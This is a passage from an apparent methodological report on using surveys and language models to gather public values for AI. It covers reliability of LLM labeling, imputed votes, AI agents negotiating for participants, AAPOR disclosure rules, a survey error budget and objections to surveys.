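Projects that receive too many comments for people to read often use language models to filter, sort or summarize them. Models can match human coders reasonably well. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* compared how two people and a model identified the values in PRISM participants' instructions. On the same sample, agreement was 0.49 between the two people and 0.55 between a person and the model, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One of the two people had already seen the model's results, which may have raised the second figure. The model did worse when it created the categories itself. As it read more responses, its categories became too broad or repetitive, and it rarely corrected them.

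A model that gives the same answer every time can still be consistently wrong. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models label the tweets from the 2023 experiment under 12 versions of the task. The versions varied in whether the model judged offensive language and hate speech together, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to report its confidence. Typical agreement was 0.91 when the same model repeated the same version, and 0.76 when only the version changed.

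Depending on the model and version, the share of tweets labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. The standard deviation between versions was about 5.7 percentage points for language models and 2.7 to 3.3 points for people. With the choice of model and version included, the variance of the estimated share was 76.7 times the sampling variance for offensive language and 110.6 times for hate speech. The labels for 3,000 tweets were therefore about as informative as a random sample, without these errors, of 39 tweets for offensive language and 27 for hate speech.

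Asking the models how confident they were did not solve the problem. Their confidence predicted whether they would repeat a label better than it predicted whether people would agree with it, and asking about confidence changed some labels. Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing several reasonable versions instead. Anthropic could do this with its 80,508 interviews by having different models code a few thousand transcripts under different instructions. If the share coded as positive ranged from 60% to 75%, the published 67% would need a much wider margin of error.

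Language models also have response biases, but these do not mirror people's. Braun gave five models several forms of questions about legal texts. In English, replacing a choice between two labels with a yes-or-no question increased answers equivalent to the second label ("no") by 31 to 203%, depending on the model. A tendency to disagree does not explain this alone, because four of the five models still said "no" more often than they had chosen the second label when the question was whether they disagreed with a classification, so that "no" meant agreement. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently.

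Such a bias could affect how developers clean survey data. If a model tends to say "no", developers who ask it "Is this comment irrelevant?" will keep too many comments, and those who ask "Is this comment relevant?" will remove too many. Developers can ask both questions about a sample of comments and have people read the ones where the answers conflict.

### Predicting missing votes

Software can predict how participants would have voted on statements they never saw. Collective Constitutional AI had 1,002 participants but only about 140 votes per statement, so most of a complete table of each participant's vote on each statement would have been predictions.

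Suppose 80% of each opinion group supports a statement. The software correctly predicts 95% of the supporters but only half of the opponents, perhaps because most statements are popular and "agree" is usually a safe guess. It would then predict 86% support (0.80 × 95 + 0.20 × 50). Combining 140 real votes with 862 predictions gives 85.2% support, which raises the group-aware consensus score from 0.64 to 0.725, just above the project's cutoff. A statement that would have been rejected therefore becomes a principle, even though more than 85% of the individual predictions are correct.

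The organizers could correct this by also making predictions for the 140 people who voted. If the predictions overstate support by 6 points in that group, they can subtract 6 points from the overall prediction. But the size of the correction is uncertain, so the corrected estimate would have a standard error of about 3.1 points, compared with 3.4 points for the 140 votes alone. In this example, the 862 predictions add very little information after the correction.

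### Models that stand in for people

Some researchers use language models as survey respondents, for example to test questions before asking people. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested nine models for five known effects of question wording and format on people's answers, including acquiescence and the difference between "forbid" and "not allow". No model showed the human pattern on all five. Every model also changed its answers in response to at least some spelling mistakes or scrambled letters that don't affect people's answers. Models trained with RLHF reacted less to the wording changes but more to the spelling mistakes. These models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but anyone who wants to pretest questions on a newer model should repeat the comparison.

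A more recent proposal keeps people involved but has AI agents speak for them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had an agent interview each person and then negotiate a policy with other agents. They first tested this with simulated people, whose answers also came from a language model. In 1,000 discussions about rules for groups of AI agents, the agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible point. The simulated people were also easily satisfied with the results. The researchers had to switch to a task with built-in conflict, in which agents divided a budget among four priorities.

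They then ran 5,947 budget discussions to find out what gave an agent influence. They measured how closely the final budget matched the one the simulated person wanted:

similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences between the two budgets

If a person wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities, and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

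Agents had more influence when they wrote longer messages, were less cooperative, stated their preferences in numbers, or spoke later. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on the other four models, and those based on Mistral Large had less. Two people with equally strong opinions could therefore have unequal influence if they gave their agents different instructions or used different models. This resembles the problem of some participants casting more votes than others, but giving each person equal weight would not solve it, since each already has one agent.

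The researchers also tested the method with 746 people recruited through Prolific, each of whom took part in three processes. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when people joined a discussion with AI agents directly, 6.9 when an agent took part on their behalf, and 6.1 when they gave their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Anthis and colleagues report that representation by an agent recovered 68% of the difference in satisfaction between the single AI system and direct participation, and 82% of the difference in perceived fairness. The 68% figure comes from one questionnaire, and their other two measures of satisfaction imply about 58% and 40%.

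Participants' satisfaction doesn't show that the agents represented them accurately, although participants generally thought they did. An agent also argues for the opinion a person gave in the interview, but people may change their minds during a discussion. Participants changed their preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 points when an agent spoke for them. An agent that checked back with the person before the final decision could account for such changes, but would save the person less time.

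## What survey researchers recommend for the whole design

Many of the errors described so far have their own remedy, such as reversed statements for acquiescence or team translation for badly translated questions. Survey researchers also recommend practices that protect a whole study. Few of these are expensive, but most have to be planned before data collection begins.

### Deciding what to estimate

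Researchers should first write down their target population and the quantity they want to estimate. This takes little effort and helps them notice early when a sampling frame leaves out half the population or a question measures something other than that quantity. For Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues named US adults as their target population.

The quantity is harder to settle. For a constitution, it could be the share of people who accept a principle, the share who think it important, or the support in the group that likes it least, and each could produce a different list. Huang and colleagues chose group-aware consensus to protect small groups from the majority, yet *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule. Both views are partly right. A statement passed with about 85% agreement in each of the two opinion groups, so one group could block a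 principle, but a minority of 15% spread across both could not. The project also gave all votes equal weight, although the researchers acknowledge that some principles probably matter more to people than others.

### Testing the questions

In a cognitive interview, a researcher gives a draft question to one person at a time and asks them to think aloud as they answer, or to explain the question in their own words. Suppose the draft is "The AI should be unbiased". One person may want the AI to present both sides of every dispute, while another wants it to state the facts even when they favor one side. Both would vote "Agree", so you couldn't see the difference from their votes. Asking the question twice wouldn't reveal it either, because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can read it that way every time.

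Researchers can find common misreadings with a few interviews. If one person in ten misreads a question, the chance of interviewing at least one such person is 65% in 10 interviews and 88% in 20. This is too few interviews to show how common the misreading is. After revising the questions, researchers run a pilot, a small version of the study in which they check response rates, response times and the number of "don't know" answers. Eckman and colleagues write that many surveys spend weeks or months drafting, testing and revising their questions. They suggest that similar testing could improve the instructions given to labelers, but they cite no experiment showing that it does.

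Tahaei and colleagues found problems in a draft survey about the benefits and risks of AI by going through it with people who had spent most of their lives in countries the researchers wanted to include. They learned that in Japan, a request for "stories" about AI could mean either factual events or gossip, and that in Australia, people may expect a survey to recognize Indigenous identity.

Huang and colleagues ran pilots that led them to add the familiarity screen and the seed statements. As they describe them, the pilots showed whether people could do the task, but not what people took a statement to mean. Organizers can't test statements in advance if participants write them during the vote, but they could interview a dozen participants afterward about the statements near the cutoff.

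### Experiments, repeated items and process data

Researchers have to build wording experiments and repeated questions into the software from the start. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PRISM and PluriHarms because the more widely used preference datasets rarely include repeat ratings of the same response by the same person. Without repeats, nobody can check how stable those ratings were.

A wording experiment need not reduce the precision of the overall result. If 500 people answer each of two wordings, the average of the two has the same sampling error as 1,000 answers to one wording. Repeating an item does take time that a participant could spend on a new one. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that checking everything would be too expensive for large projects, and that nobody knows how much checking is needed to improve the data. Huang and colleagues leave it to future work to test how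 sensitive their results are to their methodological choices.

Web surveys can also record process data, which survey researchers call paradata, at little cost. Researchers can use it while people are still answering. Eckman and colleagues cite a study in which respondents who clicked through too quickly saw a message about their speed. The messages slowed them down without making them quit early. Rodemann and colleagues write that process data can also contain information about how strongly people prefer one option to another, which a plain ranking leaves out.

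Some fast answers come from people with firm opinions, so researchers should look for other signs of carelessness, such as contradictory votes, before they exclude anyone. Polis records the time of every vote, so the organizers of Collective Constitutional AI could have checked for fast answers without collecting more data.

### Rules and checks for the processing

If researchers decide which answers to exclude after they have seen the results, they can favor a result without meaning to. Suppose a statement is just below the cutoff for inclusion, and each of four reasonable exclusion rules has a 30% chance of lifting it above. If the rules were independent, there would be a 76% chance that at least one of them lifts it. Rules applied to the same data overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but trying several rules still makes inclusion more likely than using one.

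Huang and colleagues set their moderation criteria in advance, based on existing guidelines for Polis. The people who divided and merged the statements worked separately, then settled their disagreements by discussion. The researchers admit they had no "true" reference point for the cutoff, but they took the number of ideas from Anthropic's existing constitution, which at least made it harder to adjust the cutoff to suit particular statements.

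The main drawback of setting rules in advance is less flexibility. If a rule turns out to be poor, researchers can depart from it and report the results with and without it. Tahaei and colleagues warn against treating registering methods in advance as the only mark of a valid study, because exploratory work also has value.

Once researchers have a list of principles, they should show it to participants. This can catch mistakes in merging and rewording that better questions would not prevent. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes a process with two such checks. The organizers hold a dialogue on Remesh and use GPT-4 to turn points of consensus into policy clauses. Experts improve the draft, members of the public help revise it in another dialogue, and the organizers then measure support for the final version among a representative sample of the public.

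In Collective Constitutional AI, the statements people voted on were later merged and reworded, and OpenAI did not ask participants about its final proposals. Asking 400 people to check the final wording would cost $2,000 at $5 each. Some people would approve any text, so it would be better to ask participants to choose between the new wording and an alternative. The check should also include new people, because returning participants may share the biases of the original sample.

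### What researchers should disclose

Huang and colleagues published the anonymized votes and statements, the code they used to create the constitution, their screening questions, and screenshots of the web app. Outsiders can use these to examine details the paper leaves open. For example, its chart of the two opinion groups shows 708 and 386 people, a total of 92 more than the 1,002 participants.

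Eckman and colleagues want AI researchers to release information about labeling, including the instructions, examples, test questions and details about the labelers. They cite an analysis in which polling companies that had joined a transparency program outperformed those that had not. Careful companies may be more willing to join, so the analysis does not show that disclosure improves polls.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) runs the program and also sets disclosure standards, which its members amended in June 2026. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) has 12 items that researchers must disclose when they release results. Several bear directly on value elicitation:

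- the exact wording of the questions, and any earlier material that might have influenced the answers
- instructions to interviewers, including chatbots
- the source of the sample, and whether it is a probability sample, an opt-in sample or AI-generated
- payment, languages and dates
- the number of human responses
- weighting, and checks for bots, repeat participants and careless answers
- the tasks AI performed, and how people checked its work

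Researchers who skipped quality checks or weighting have to say so. Researchers who use an opt-in sample may publish a margin of error only if they define it and explain the model behind it. This rule covers figures like the 0.6-point margin that Anthropic published for its survey of YouGov panel members.

Other information is due within 30 days of a request, including how the panel recruits its members, how researchers screened participants, and the figures needed to calculate participation rates. For an AI project, these figures would show how many people ignored the invitation or failed the screen. Researchers should also share their data, with identifying details removed, but may hold it back for up to a year.

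In a summary written before the vote, AAPOR (2026) says it will no longer review its code on a fixed five-year cycle because AI's role is changing too quickly. The new code bars members from calling AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey".

The items on AI come from the report by Rothschild and colleagues and were still awaiting the vote when AAPOR released the report in May 2026. The report requires these disclosures, including a plain description of what the AI did, whenever AI interviewed people, simulated respondents or analyzed data. It does not prescribe a method for checking the AI's work, because the right method depends on the task.

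Rothschild and colleagues recommend that researchers report more detail about studies that others may want to reproduce, and urge journals to require this for publication. The details would include the model's name and version, the prompts, the dates of use, known biases, and whether the system remembered earlier conversations. If AI conducted interviews, researchers would also say whether they can release the transcripts. Outsiders could use this information about Anthropic's interviews with Claude users to test whether another model or prompt gives similar results.

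The report generally exempts AI that helps write a questionnaire from disclosure, on the grounds that readers can judge the finished questions. Rothschild and colleagues put translating questions in this category too. This is a weakness for international projects, because a reader who knows only English can't judge a question machine-translated into Hindi. Disclosure also doesn't make a study good, since a developer could comply fully by reporting that it used an opt-in panel, one wording of each question and no pretest.

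### How academic surveys about AI compare

Tahaei and colleagues examined 44 papers with public surveys about AI, most of them from 2022 to early 2024, to see how well the papers reported their methods.

| Information | Papers that did not report it |
|---|---|
| Testing of materials before data collection | 38 |
| Payment of participants | 35 |
| Ethics approval or informed consent | 20 |
| Funding | 15 |
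| Where participants came from | 10 |

Only nine papers included study materials such as the questionnaire, and four included the data. Eleven had no author from the countries they studied. Researchers may have done things their papers don't mention, so these figures are a better measure of what papers report than of what researchers did. The review left out research by companies and polling organizations, so it doesn't show how AI developers' own surveys compare.

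The reviewers were equally critical of their own pilot survey. In 2023, they recruited 50 people on Prolific in each of six countries: Australia, Chile, Israel, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They removed six people who failed attention checks and 12 whose answers appeared to be AI-generated or copied from the internet, which left 282. They wanted to include more than 30 countries but could not find enough participants in many of them. The six countries are on different continents, so the reviewers could have advertised the study as spanning "six continents". They use this to show how easily a sample can sound more representative than it is.

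They had followed much of the standard advice, including expert review, attention checks and two small test rounds, but they still found assumptions in their questions. By asking how AI could benefit people or put them at risk, they had assumed that consequences are what matters morally. They could instead have asked what rules a beneficial AI should follow, or how people would describe a generous AI. Researchers who collect values need to notice such choices when they decide what to estimate, because a pretest may show only that people understand the question.

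### An error budget

Researchers with a limited budget can use the mean squared error to decide which improvement to buy. Suppose a developer has surveyed 1,000 people in English and Spanish about one principle and has $10,000 left. The example makes these assumptions:

- Support is near 50%, so the sampling variance is 2.5 (in squared percentage points).
- Reasonable wordings give results with a standard deviation of 4 points, which adds a variance of 16 for one wording or 8 for the average of two.
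- Half the sample answered in Spanish, and a translation error raised their support by 6 points, for an overall bias of 3.
- A quarter of those invited took part, and they support the principle more than the population does, for a bias of 4.

Each extra respondent costs $5, the amount Tahaei and colleagues paid. The other prices are invented: $3,000 for a translation review that removes the error, $2,000 for a second wording, and $50 for each nonrespondent who agrees to answer. Any leftover money goes to more respondents.

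| Use of the $10,000 | Bias | Variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 18.5 | 8.2 points |
| 2,000 more respondents | 7 | 16.8 | 8.1 points |
| Second wording and 1,600 more respondents | 7 | 9.0 | 7.6 points |
| Translation review and 1,400 more respondents | 4 | 17.0 | 5.7 points |
| Follow-up of 200 nonrespondents | 3 | 23.2 | 5.7 points |
| Translation review, second wording and follow-up of 100 nonrespondents | 0 | 22.2 | 4.7 points |

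Spending the whole budget on more respondents barely helps. Following up with 200 nonrespondents removes the nonresponse bias, but only if they resemble the other nonrespondents. It also increases the variance, because those 200 people stand for the three-quarters of the population who did not answer. If there were no other bias, the follow-up would be a better use of the money than 2,000 more respondents only when the nonresponse bias exceeded about 2.5 points.

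The result depends on the direction of the biases as well as their size. If participants supported the principle 4 points less than the population did, the two biases would nearly cancel, and the original survey would have a typical error of only 4.4 points. Correcting the translation alone would then raise that error to 5.7 points. A developer shouldn't rely on biases cancelling, because they may not do so on the next question. But since correcting one error can make the result worse, it makes sense to look for several at once. When their sizes are unknown, a small test of each is a sensible first expense.

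### Objections to using surveys

Eckman and colleagues argue that the mix of labelers matters, even for seemingly factual tasks. In one study they cite, people in the United States were more likely than people in India to see a bird in ambiguous images. They are responding to the objection that labeling, unlike a poll, need not estimate what share of the public holds a view. That objection has some force for preference data, but it doesn't apply to a constitution with a cutoff, because the developer uses estimated shares to decide which principles to include.

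Probability samples are often too slow and expensive for routine labeling, where developers need tens of thousands of judgments. Eckman and colleagues also doubt that random recruitment would work there, because many people have no interest in labeling data. Constitutions need far fewer answers, so a developer could collect proposals from a cheap opt-in sample, then ask a probability panel to vote on the best 100. If 800 people each voted on 50 of them, every proposal would receive about 400 votes, with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. Paying each person $10 would cost $8,000, plus the panel company's charges.

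Some critics think surveys are the wrong way to collect values. Tahaei and colleagues cite a ladder of citizen participation that puts attitude surveys on the fourth of eight rungs, "consultation". Participants answer questions that others have chosen, rarely see the results, and have no control over how researchers use them. Tahaei and colleagues would prefer researchers to design surveys with the affected communities, and they suggest combining large surveys with smaller in-depth studies.

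Survey researchers don't want to abandon surveys, however, and the alternatives also have problems. A committee of 20 people can explain its reasons and negotiate, but it can't show how many others agree. Deliberation gives people more time to think, but fewer take part. Huang and colleagues defend public voting partly as a fair procedure, in which everyone can express a view and people may accept a result they disagree with. Survey errors are still a problem under that defense, because people left out of the sampling frame had no part in the procedure.

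Rodemann and colleagues object more fundamentally to training AI on observed human behavior before deployment. Their main example is transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. People generally accept this rule but often break it when they face many choices, so a model that imitates their choices also learns to break it. The researchers suggest applying the rule during the survey, so that after a person chooses A over B and B over C, the software records A over C without asking. This guarantees consistent answers, but asking might have revealed that one of the first two choices was a mistake.

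They also argue that people's preferences can change as they use AI, so developers may be measuring opinions that earlier models helped form. Setting principles in advance does not avoid this problem if the people who set them use AI too.

To support their case, the researchers compared two methods of generating text with the same language model. One method scored higher on resemblance to human writing, and the other scored higher on criteria set in advance. Human judges also preferred the second method's text for its coherence 66% of the time. This is a good argument against assuming that people want a model to write as they do. But the researchers used people's judgments to decide which measure was better, so the experiment does not show that developers can do without those judgments.

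A developer also can't use transitivity to decide whether a chatbot should give medical advice. Rodemann and colleagues say it is easy to find rules of rational preference that meet "broad social consensus". But a developer would need a survey to find out whether that consensus exists for rules about how a chatbot should behave.
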